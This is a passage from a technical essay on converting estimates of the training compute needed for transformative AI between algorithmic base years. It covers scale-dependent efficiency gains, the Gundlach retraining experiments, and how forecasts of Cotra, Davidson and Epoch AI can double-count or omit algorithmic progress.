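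Each simulation run should also keep the rate it draws for the whole period. Drawing a new, independent rate every year lets fast and slow years cancel out, which cuts the standard deviation of a three-year conversion from 0.41 to 0.23 OOM. This understates the uncertainty, because researchers are mostly unsure about the long-run average rate rather than yearly variation around it. Epoch AI correctly draws a rate at the start of each run and keeps it. When the rate changes partway through the period, as it probably did after 2023, every estimate in a run should use the same sequence of rates.

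Cotra's report uses fixed halving times, so it has no such draw. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought her forecast was overconfident because she treated the pace of algorithmic progress and of changes in compute prices as "static singular values".

Sometimes two estimates need different rates, for instance because one already assumes good data and the other doesn't. Their draws should still be correlated. One way to achieve this is to draw a common rate and multiply it by the share of progress that counts for each estimate. Epoch AI's domain-transfer factor works like this. The shares can also be uncertain, and separate draws are appropriate for any part of that uncertainty that is specific to one estimate.

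### What to report

Readers can check or redo a conversion only if they know what went into it. A converted estimate should come with:

- the original figure and its base year, and whether it is a median, a central estimate or an upper bound
- the rate in OOM a year, its source, and whether it includes gains from data and post-training
- the common year
- the uncertainty that the conversion adds, separate from the uncertainty in the original estimate.

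The original year is the easiest of these to lose, and one way to keep it is to include it in the estimate's name. For example, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which runs Cotra's model on predictions from a forecasting tournament, calls her figure the "2020 training computation requirement".

For the worked example, a full report might read: "The median is 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Converting it to 2023 at 0.43 OOM a year (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training only) gives 5 × 10³¹ 2023-FLOP. Across the 95% interval for the rate, the converted median ranges from 4 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² 2023-FLOP." A reader who prefers 6× a year can then subtract 2.33 OOM from the original figure instead of 1.29 and get 5 × 10³⁰ 2023-FLOP.

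## When the conversion factor depends on the scale of training

The conversions so far assume that algorithmic progress reduces compute requirements by the same factor at every scale of training. A factor measured at 10²² FLOP is too small for a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP if better methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, and too large if they save proportionally less. Nobody has trained a model with anywhere near 10³⁵ FLOP, so the assumption has to be based on trends among much smaller training runs.

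### Two methods with different exponents

Suppose an old method and a new one do equally well with 10¹⁸ FLOP. Their reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above the floor E, falls as C^−0.05 with the old method and C^−0.06 with the new one, where C is training compute. If both have a reducible loss of R₀ at 10¹⁸ FLOP, then

old method: reducible loss = R₀ × (C_old/10¹⁸)^−0.05

new method: reducible loss = R₀ × (C_new/10¹⁸)^−0.06

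To find how much compute the old method needs to match the new one, set the two losses equal. R₀ cancels, and turning both sides upside down removes the minus signs:

(C_old/10¹⁸)^0.05 = (C_new/10¹⁸)^0.06

Raising both sides to the power of 20 gives

C_old/10¹⁸ = (C_new/10¹⁸)^1.2

The gain is C_old/C_new, so the last step is to divide both sides by C_new/10¹⁸:

gain = (C_new/10¹⁸)^0.2

At 10¹⁸ FLOP there is no gain. The new method is about 16 times (10^1.2) as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,600 times (10^3.2) at 10³⁴ FLOP.

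These gains apply to a given amount of compute spent with the new method. A forecaster converting a requirement to a later base year starts with the old method's compute, and so needs the equation the other way round:

C_new/10¹⁸ = (C_old/10¹⁸)^(1/1.2)

This lowers the requirement by one-sixth of its distance above 10¹⁸, measured in OOM. The table's last column shows the yearly rate a researcher would infer if the new method came three years after the old one.

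| Requirement with the old method | Requirement with the new method | Conversion factor | Apparent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1 | 1× |
| 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10 | 2.2× |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ | 100 | 4.6× |
| 10³⁶ | 10³³ | 1,000 | 10× |

A researcher who measured the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would report progress of 2.2× a year. Applying that rate to a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP would give 10³⁵ FLOP, which is two orders of magnitude too high.

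The conversion also brings estimates closer together. Requirements of 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ from the same base year are 6 OOM apart with the old method but only 5 with the new one. The standard deviation of a forecaster's distribution shrinks by one-sixth too. A constant factor would change neither the gap nor the standard deviation.

### Retraining the old methods

The main evidence that real improvements behave like this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had calculated by extrapolating their halving time for language models. Gundlach's team trained models with old and new methods and compared them, rather than fitting a trend to published results.

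The researchers began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they retuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, gave a gain of 1.17×. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44×, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range.

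The combined gain was smaller still. The team built a "retro" transformer with four older components, which should have needed 3.55 times as much compute if the separate gains multiplied, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers is therefore likely to overestimate the conversion factor.

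The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before the transformer. At a loss of 5.3, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. They multiplied this by rough estimates from other research of 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was about 76×, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

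Scaling experiments accounted for much of the difference. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same text, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. Reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. By the same derivation as above, the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, which in orders of magnitude is almost twice as fast as the gain in the invented example. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so most of the steeper slope came with the original transformer.

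Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with the transformer gave a 352× efficiency gain. Better balancing model size and data, which they also treat as scale-dependent, contributed 3.7×, and the scale-independent improvements contributed 2.6×. These factors multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a log scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20×.

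The paper divides 22,000 by 3,360 to get a remaining gap of 6.5×, and suggests that better data or many small innovations might fill it. But the 22,000-fold figure covers 2014 to 2023, while the 3,360-fold figure starts in 2012. From 2012 to 2023, a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 54,000×, which makes the gap 16×. The yearly rates are easier to compare. The 3,360-fold figure works out to 2.1× a year and the 8.4-month halving time to 2.7×, which compound to 9× and 20× over three years.

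The estimate for 2023 extrapolates almost 5 orders of magnitude beyond the largest transformers in the experiments, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The team tested what would happen if the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP kept at their measured values. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year.

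Tuning could also bias the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope, which would reduce the transformer's advantage at large scales.

Even so, Gundlach and colleagues' result for the transformer is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer improved compute efficiency by 6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain about 50 times as large near 10²² FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that switching to a transformer lowers reducible loss by a fixed percentage, so their model could hardly have shown a rapidly growing gain. The retraining experiments are better evidence on whether the gain grows, but they leave its size at 10²² FLOP very uncertain.

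### Progress compared with what?

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the method used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but using the same method.

The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens as compute increases. Their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2×. The first comparison seems to show rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody in the example has invented anything since the series began.

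The zero depends on mixture of experts having a constant gain, which is doubtful. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain increases with compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP and tested this with a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens, and took less than a seventh of the compute to train.

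Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses this result to argue that Gundlach's team understated the role of scale. It also cites an estimate by Krajewski and colleagues of a 20× gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimated gains differ in size, but both grow with compute. If the gain grows, the series would show some progress even when measured against ordinary transformers, but at a different rate than against LSTMs.

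Real data show a similar problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for later models that matched the performance of three well-known ones with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months (a 1.7× reduction per year), compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1×) and every 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3×). Few models were available for each comparison, so noise may explain part of the spread.

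A base-year conversion should measure gains against the method used in the base year. Most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers had already done by 2020. The transformer's lead over LSTMs has continued to widen as training runs have grown, but that isn't algorithmic progress since 2020.

Without the transformer's 352×, Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls to a little under 10×. Some of the remaining gain also dates from before 2020, so these results suggest a factor of at most about 10 for 2020 to 2023, compared with 20 at the standard language-model rate. Better data could explain some of the difference, since the 3,360-fold total excludes it.

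### Extrapolating to 10³⁰ FLOP and beyond

Most of the main compute requirements lie between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP. In the data behind the 2.7× rate, about 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Applying the rate to these requirements therefore means extrapolating 8 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond most of the data.

A conversion factor measured on smaller models applies to larger ones only if the improvement's gain stays constant with scale. If the gain grows with scale, the factor is too small and the converted requirement comes out too high. If the gain shrinks, the converted requirement comes out too low.

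Mixture of experts is the clearest recent case of a gain that grows with scale. In Tian and colleagues' fitted formula, the gain at their recommended settings increases roughly as C^0.1, so a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP would become about 45× at 10³⁰ and 110× at 10³⁴. Those larger numbers are too far extrapolated to rely on, since the main experiments ran from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but using a constant gain would assume that the growth stops.

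The efficiency gain from a better optimizer may stay constant as training scales up. An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters, and most large language models use one called AdamW. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested three newer optimizers on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All three were consistently about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW.

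*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) instead found that the gain from the same family of optimizers shrinks from 1.4× in the smallest models to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues suspect that poor tuning of the larger models explains such results. When they used the wrong rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as models grew, their own gains quickly disappeared too.

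The gain also has to hold up in longer training runs. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compares optimizers on training runs of different lengths. Muon, a newer optimizer, needs 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer training tokens than AdamW at most lengths. ADANA, another newer optimizer, is behind Muon in short runs but catches up in longer ones. A single short test would therefore exaggerate Muon's advantage over ADANA in long runs.

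The gain from filtering training data may shrink as the scale of training grows. Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web and keep only what seems to be of good quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions of the same text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text after enough training.

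They then varied the amount of text and extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Training on unfiltered text could become better than using a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is within the range of the compute requirements. This result applies when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, so filtering may still be useful today. But it suggests that a saving from filtering at 10²² FLOP shouldn't count in full toward a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP.

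Developers can stop using an improvement that becomes harmful at large scales, so its gain falls to 1× at worst. A 3× gain from filtering can therefore lose at most 0.5 OOM, while a gain that grows with scale has no such limit and could add several OOM. If the original factor was right at the scale where researchers measured it, scale dependence is more likely to make a converted requirement too high than too low. For 2020 to 2023, that factor may be too large because the long-run rate includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which would partly offset the error from scale dependence.

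Future improvements may also not resemble past ones. Forethought points out that some methods may show a clear benefit only in large training runs, so researchers will discover them only after compute has grown. If compute stopped growing, progress could be slower than the historical rate. But progress could also be faster, because the methods that become discoverable at 10³² FLOP could be much better than any found so far.

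### When the paradigm changes

A new paradigm could make the conversion factor depend far more strongly on scale. Davidson discussed this possibility with a reader who objected to his suggestion that AI could improve enormously without a large increase in effective compute. The reader argued that any improvement in capability is, by definition, an increase in effective compute.

Davidson replied that the size of the increase depends on which paradigm defines the unit. He imagined a new paradigm in which doubling compute improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. The same progress could then amount to more than 10 OOM of effective compute when measured in the old paradigm, but only a couple of OOM when measured in the new one.

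Because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, each OOM of compute in his imagined paradigm is worth about 10 OOM in the old one. If the two paradigms performed equally well at 10²⁶ FLOP, a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP in the old paradigm would be 10²⁷ FLOP in the new one. The conversion factor would be a billion at 10³⁶ FLOP but 1 at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a researcher who compared the paradigms at 10²⁶ FLOP would conclude that nothing had improved.

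Both units are consistent, but new-paradigm FLOP are more useful for estimating how much hardware a developer still needs. Old-paradigm FLOP measure AI progress relative to what the earlier methods could have done. A forecaster who states the requirement in old units must also measure the supply in old units, including how much more each operation achieves as training runs grow. Multiplying by the same efficiency factor every year would miss this gain from scale.

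This is unlikely to be a serious problem for conversions from 2020 to 2023, since the leading language models in those years were transformers that learned mainly by predicting text. It is more of a concern after 2023 because developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcing their successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. Forethought notes that a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, so the method may work badly below a certain scale. It suspects that the gain from this training grows strongly with compute but acknowledges that nobody has measured it cleanly. If the gain does grow that way, even the faster rates for recent years could be too low for a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP.

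### The case for a constant factor

The best defense of a constant factor is that the available data can't support a more detailed one. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues model capability as k ln F + b, where F is training compute, and attribute all algorithmic progress to b, which gives the same compute saving at every scale. They point out that algorithms could also improve by raising k, so that extra compute adds more capability and the saving grows with scale. But testing this would require comparing frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, and they had too few.

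Among models with similar training compute, capability rose by an estimated 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, at compute levels from about 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic gains grew steadily with scale, the increase should be faster at the higher levels, but the estimates show no clear trend. Each rests on only 3 to 10 models, so a real trend could easily be hidden.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested scale dependence more formally. They compared roughly 90 versions of their statistical model, some of which let the exponents vary, including over time. The version with fixed exponents predicted held-out results only slightly better than the alternatives. That is a reason to prefer the simpler model, but it's weak evidence that the exponents are constant.

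Some experiments support constant exponents more directly. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that changing the optimizer, or replacing LSTMs with another recurrent network, didn't change how fast loss fell with more data. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several architectures for translation. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs on speech, which agrees with the newer result for text. Perhaps most improvements don't change the exponent, but a few important ones do.

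Measuring an exponent well enough to extrapolate is very difficult. Qiu and colleagues calculate that when loss falls as C^−0.05, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. In the invented example, changing the new method's exponent from 0.06 to 0.055 alters its reducible loss by only 2.3% between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Poor tuning could easily cause an error of that size. But for a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, the conversion factor is 28 with an exponent of 0.055, 460 with 0.06, and 4,900 with 0.065.

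A constant factor is therefore a reasonable central choice for converting from 2020 to 2023, but it should come with a calculation of what happens if the gain grows. Suppose the factor is f OOM at 10²² FLOP and the new method's exponent is ρ times the old one's. Then

log₁₀ R_new = log₁₀ R_old − f − (log₁₀ R_old − 22) × (1 − 1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the last term disappears and the factor is constant. The retro and modern transformers had exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, which give a ρ of about 1.045. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably treat that difference as negligible for their extrapolation to 2023, but it matters for a compute requirement. With the standard factor of 20, or 1.29 OOM, a requirement of 10^35 2020-FLOP becomes 10^33.7 2023-FLOP if the gain is constant, 10^33.1 if ρ is 1.045, and 10^31.5 if ρ is 1.2, as in the invented example.

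## Counting algorithmic progress only once

A forecaster can count algorithmic progress in either the compute requirement or the supply of effective compute. Counting it in both makes the forecast date too early, and omitting it makes the date too late. These mistakes are easy to miss because each number can look reasonable by itself. Recalculating the forecast with a different base year exposes most of them, since a correct forecast gives the same date whichever base year is used.

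### Why the base year cancels

Let P(t) be the physical FLOP of the largest training run in year t, and let A(b, t) be the factor by which algorithms improve between years b and t. If the requirement is R(b) in base year b, TAI arrives in the year t when

P(t) × A(b, t) = R(b)

Now change the base year to c. The requirement becomes R(c) = R(b) / A(b, c), and the supply becomes P(t) × A(c, t). Because progress compounds, A(b, t) = A(b, c) × A(c, t). Dividing both sides of the first equation by A(b, c) therefore gives

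P(t) × A(c, t) = R(c)

This is the forecast in the new unit, and t hasn't changed.

Suppose TAI requires 10³³ 2020-FLOP and the largest training run of 2023 uses 10²⁵ physical FLOP. Suppose also that physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of Davidson's model, takes similar rates from Epoch AI's trend data. At these rates, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 OOM.

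In 2020-FLOP, three years of algorithmic progress make the 2023 run equivalent to 10^26.43, which is 6.57 OOM short of the requirement. In 2023-FLOP, the run is 10^25 and the requirement is 10^31.57, so the gap is still 6.57 OOM. It closes in 6.1 years in both cases. The other rows of the table show what happens when the run and the requirement are in different units.

| Requirement | Supply | Years from 2023 to TAI | Error |
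|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-FLOP | 2020-FLOP | 6.1 | none |
| 2023-FLOP | 2023-FLOP | 6.1 | none |
| 2023-FLOP | 2020-FLOP | 4.8 | 1.3 years early |
| 2020-FLOP | 2023-FLOP | 7.4 | 1.3 years late |
| Falls every year as algorithms improve | 2020-FLOP | 3.3 | 2.8 years early |
| 2023-FLOP | Physical FLOP | 10.9 | 4.8 years late |
| 2020-FLOP | Physical FLOP | 13.3 | 7.2 years late |

Combining a falling requirement with effective compute causes a larger error than a mismatched base year because it counts every future year of progress twice, as well as the years before 2023. Someone could easily make this mistake by combining two accurate descriptions of the Direct Approach. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method, describes algorithmic progress as an adjustment to the requirement over time. Epoch AI keeps the requirement fixed and multiplies the supply of compute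 by algorithmic progress. A reader who takes the falling requirement from the guide and the effective FLOP from Epoch AI gets the 2.8-year error in the table. Combining Cotra's falling requirement with Davidson's effective compute also counts progress twice.

A mismatch in base years has a more limited effect. If the two sides are n years apart, the error in OOM is n times the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Dividing by the growth of effective compute turns this into years:

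shift in date = n × (algorithmic progress) / (growth of effective compute)

with both rates in OOM a year. In the example, algorithms provide 44% of the growth, so a three-year mismatch moves the date by 1.3 years. While the rates stay constant, the date can't move by more than the mismatch itself.

The forecast date can move further if growth in effective compute slows before TAI arrives. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, effective compute in Cotra's forecast grows by 0.36 OOM a year at first and by 0.26 after spending reaches its limit. At the slower pace, miscounting three years of threefold annual progress (1.43 OOM) would move the date by five and a half years.

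### What the test can miss

To run the test, a reader has to recalculate the requirement from the published number and its original base year, and the supply from physical FLOP, with the algorithmic multiplier set to 1 in the new base year. Dividing the requirement and the finished supply curve by the same number proves nothing, because even a wrong forecast passes.

The test can't detect a mislabeled base year. If a requirement depends on 2022 methods but is labeled a 2020 figure, every conversion will start from the wrong year, but the date will still stay the same. Finding the error requires checking where the number came from.

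Any other amount stated in effective FLOP also needs converting, including Davidson's 10³² for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The 4 OOM between that amount and AGI stays the same because it is a ratio. Limits on algorithmic progress also need adjusting, but are easier to overlook. Epoch AI's median limit is a 5.2 OOM improvement over the base year. Moving the base year from 2022 to 2026 while leaving the limit at 5.2 OOM can let algorithms end up about 1.5 OOM better than the original model allowed. This hardly affects Epoch AI's simulation runs in which TAI arrives soon, but it could matter for the slowest tenth, in which TAI arrives in 2084 or later.

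The date can also move because a conversion is more accurate than the forecast it started from. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's study objects to multiplying hardware by a single software factor. The reviewer uses Droppo and Elibol's speech-recognition results, in which loss falls with compute C as C^−0.167 for LSTMs and C^−0.197 for transformers. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage is about 150 times larger at 10³⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁴. A model that applies the advantage measured at 10²⁴ FLOP all the way to 10³⁶ leaves out 2.2 OOM of progress. Three such breakthroughs would leave out a factor of several million.

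The cancellation still holds when the conversion from LSTM-FLOP to transformer-FLOP depends on scale, as long as larger amounts always convert to larger amounts and the same conversion is applied to both supply and the requirement. Supply then passes the requirement in the same year in either unit. If someone converts the requirement with the factor for 10³⁶ FLOP but the supply with the factor for 10²⁴, the date moves earlier, and in that case the original date was wrong.

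### Clocks that start in different years

Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is labeled 2020 in his study but, as noted earlier, 2022 on Epoch AI's website for the model. If the number assumes 2020 algorithms and the simulation sets software to 1 in 2022, the model leaves out two years of progress and the forecast date is too late. If the number assumes 2022 algorithms and the simulation sets software to 1 in 2020, the model counts those two years twice and the forecast date is too early.

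Two years of algorithmic progress amount to 0.24 OOM at Davidson's rate and 0.95 OOM at threefold a year. In Davidson's table comparing requirements, going from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP delays full automation from 2038 to 2044, or about two years per OOM. The conflicting labels would therefore shift the date by about half a year at Davidson's rate and nearly two years at the faster one. These are slight underestimates, because the 10³⁶ scenario also has a larger gap between 20% and full automation, which makes the date earlier. The conflict can be fixed by either dividing the requirement by two years of progress or counting software progress from 2020, but not both.

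Such labels drift easily. Davidson's 2023 post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the requirement as compute "using 2020 algorithms", then in the next sentence as the requirement "given today's ideas". At a 2.5-year doubling time, the difference is small enough to ignore in a summary, but someone who copies the second phrase into a spreadsheet would date the estimate to 2023 and leave out three years of algorithmic progress.

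The rate of software progress can drift in the same way. In Davidson's model, software doubles every 2.5 years, but when he discusses how quickly superintelligence might follow AGI, he writes that it is already doubling roughly once a year. If a reader uses the faster rate to convert the requirement from 2020 to 2023 but leaves the slower one in the supply, the requirement falls by 0.90 OOM and the supply by only 0.36. The date then moves about a year earlier only because the rates don't match.

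If the reader thinks algorithmic efficiency doubled every year from 2020 to 2023, the faster rate should be used on both sides for those years. The date will still move, but this time because the reader has changed an assumption about the world. It helps to make the two changes separately, first converting the base year at the author's own rate, which shouldn't affect the date, and then changing the rate.

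The Direct Approach sets its algorithmic multiplier to 1 in 2022, but a footnote gives the compute requirement for 2023 algorithms. If the footnote is right, the model counts the algorithmic progress between 2022 and 2023 twice.

The size of this error depends on whether one uses Epoch AI's main-text rate for computer vision, 0.4 OOM a year, or its appendix rate, 0.55. The appendix rate has an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75, which matches an internal poll that Epoch AI stopped using in July 2023. So the 0.55 is an old input left in the appendix, not an average over the uncertainty in the main text's 0.4. The appendix's rate for spending growth is also out of date.

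After the adjustment for how well vision progress carries over to TAI, the extra year is worth 0.36 OOM at the old rate and 0.27 OOM at the newer one. At the appendix's rates for algorithms and spending, the extra year brings the date forward by less than eight months, and by even less once hardware growth is included.

The 2022 subscript on Epoch AI's starting value for spending doesn't cause an error, because the formula uses each year's value to set the next year's investment. The $60 million is therefore still the investment for 2023. This makes a mistake in counting the years of algorithmic progress more likely than a mistake in numbering the years of the whole simulation.

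The right correction depends on which year the requirement comes from. If it is a 2023 figure, algorithmic progress should be counted from 2023. If it is a 2022 figure, as the 2022 scaling law suggests, the current start year is right and the footnote is wrong. Making both changes would replace the double count with an omission of the same size.

### Improvements already in the requirement

The Direct Approach takes its constants from the 2022 scaling law, so its compute requirement already includes the algorithmic progress made between 2020 and 2022. Using that requirement in a model that measures compute supply in 2020-FLOP counts this progress twice. Replacing the brain-based estimate in Davidson's model with the Direct Approach's estimate, a natural substitution to try, would make this error.

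The error is again two years of progress, or 0.24 to 0.95 OOM, and it makes the estimated date too early. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data gets counted twice. The Direct Approach assumes this balance in its compute requirement, and a supply curve that starts in 2020 includes it again as progress that makes each FLOP more effective.

Converting the requirement back to a 2020 base year before using it fixes this. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year, the unadjusted figure of 5 × 10³⁴ 2022-FLOP becomes 4.5 × 10³⁵ 2020-FLOP. Converting the supply to a 2022 base year works equally well.

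Davidson does something similar with the effective FLOP gap, the extra compute needed to get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines the gap for 2020 algorithms. One line of evidence for its size is that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOM of extra compute. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which gives 5 OOM. He lowers this to 4 because the 2022 scaling law needs less compute for the same improvement, and later methods may need less still. But his software multiplier already counts better methods as an increase in the supply of effective compute, so lowering the gap for them as well counts the same progress twice.

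Nothing in the model prevents the two adjustments from overlapping. Narrowing the gap is partly defensible if newer methods gain more from each order of magnitude of compute, because a constant software multiplier misses some of that benefit. But this is a crude way to include it, and Davidson doesn't give this reason.

Unlike most double counts, this one makes AGI arrive later. In Davidson's model, if the gap is narrower and the AGI requirement stays the same, AI needs more compute before it is useful enough to speed up research, so takeoff begins later, although it is faster. The effect is probably small, because this is only one of several lines of evidence for the gap and his overall estimate of 4 OOM is a rounded judgment.

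Thinking time could cause a larger error. Davidson suggests that letting a model think longer could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOM, which would bring his best-guess date forward by about five years. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. His model leaves this option off by default, and the reviewer urged him to turn it on.

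When Davidson wrote, the gain from thinking time was separate from measured algorithmic progress, because the measurements came from image classifiers and ordinary language models. The faster rates measured since 2023 include reasoning models, so a forecaster who turns on the option and also uses a rate of 6× a year counts part of that gain twice. Based on Ho and a colleague's tenfold estimate for early reasoning models, the overlap could be as much as 1 OOM. A rate for pre-training alone, such as 2.7× a year, avoids most of the overlap.

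### Comparing a past run with the requirement

A past training run has a physical size, while a requirement is in effective FLOP. To compare them, the forecaster has to convert one of them, and Davidson doesn't always do this. He notes that the largest run so far, PaLM in 2022, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Since his AGI requirement is 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP, he concludes that the effective FLOP gap can't exceed 12 OOM. (The published summary gives this limit as 7.5 OOM, which must be a slip, because the two figures are 11.5 OOM apart.)

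This leaves out the progress from 2020 to 2022. PaLM's training compute was equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁴ 2020-FLOP at Davidson's rate of progress, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ at threefold a year, so the distance to AGI is 11.3 or 10.6 OOM. The error makes AGI look further away than it is, and a date calculated from it would be too late. It doesn't matter for Davidson, because a limit of 12 OOM is far above his estimate of 4.

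Davidson makes the adjustment correctly elsewhere. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much physical compute to train as GPT-2, and he multiplies this by 3 to account for better algorithms, which gives the 2.5 OOM above. *Takeoff speeds update* also converts 2024 models to effective FLOP before comparing them with the requirement.

Leaving algorithmic progress out of a trend is worse than leaving it out of a single comparison, because the error grows with every step of the extrapolation. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates how much compute AI would need to automate 20% of tasks by extrapolating AI's economic value. He assumes that 2022 systems could automate 1% of tasks, that AI's value doubles every two years, and that training runs grow by 1 OOM in the same period. Going from 1% to 20% takes 4.3 doublings, which gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson reports "more than 3 × 10²⁸".

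Algorithms also improved during each of those two-year periods, so each doubling of value took more than 1 OOM of effective compute. At Davidson's own slow rate, including this progress raises the answer to about 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP. Converting the 2022 starting point accounts for 0.24 OOM of the increase, and the trend accounts for the other 1 OOM. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that including software progress would raise this figure.

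Epoch AI's adjustment for TAI not having arrived yet has the same problem, because it measures older training runs by their physical compute. This makes low compute requirements look too unlikely and the estimated arrival date slightly too late.

It is possible to check how much this matters. Epoch AI assumes that the yearly chance of TAI rises with the 0.3 power of compute, and that a developer training at the full requirement would expect to wait a year. The probability of seeing no TAI so far is then

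exp(−Σ years × (run / requirement)^0.3)

where the sum covers eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. For a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP, this is 22%. Converting the older runs to 2023-FLOP at 2.7× a year raises it to 27%, so a requirement that low becomes slightly less implausible. For 10²⁷ FLOP, the probability rises from 68% to 72%. For Epoch AI's central estimate of about 10³² FLOP, it is 99% either way.

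The missing adjustment therefore affects only the low end of the distribution. Dividing each older run's compute by the algorithmic progress between its year and 2023 would fix this but hardly change the forecast.

A forecaster can also count the absence of TAI as evidence twice. Davidson rejects simulations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, and draws new values for most of their inputs. He keeps the AGI requirement because Cotra had already lowered the probability of requirements that developers had nearly reached. Redrawing it, he notes in a footnote, would "double-count this update". A forecaster who updates Epoch AI's adjusted distribution on training runs from 2023 or earlier risks the same error.

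### Averages of unconverted estimates

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Cotra's 10^35 2020-FLOP and Barnett's 10^32 2023-FLOP. Averaging the exponents gives 10^33.5, but this mixes two base years. If algorithmic progress is 2.7× a year, the correct average is 10^34.15 2020-FLOP, or equivalently 10^32.85 2023-FLOP. Treating 10^33.5 as 2020-FLOP makes the estimate 0.65 OOM too low and the forecast date too early, because progress from 2020 to 2023 is partly counted twice. Treating it as 2023-FLOP makes the estimate 0.65 OOM too high and the date too late, because some of that progress is left out.

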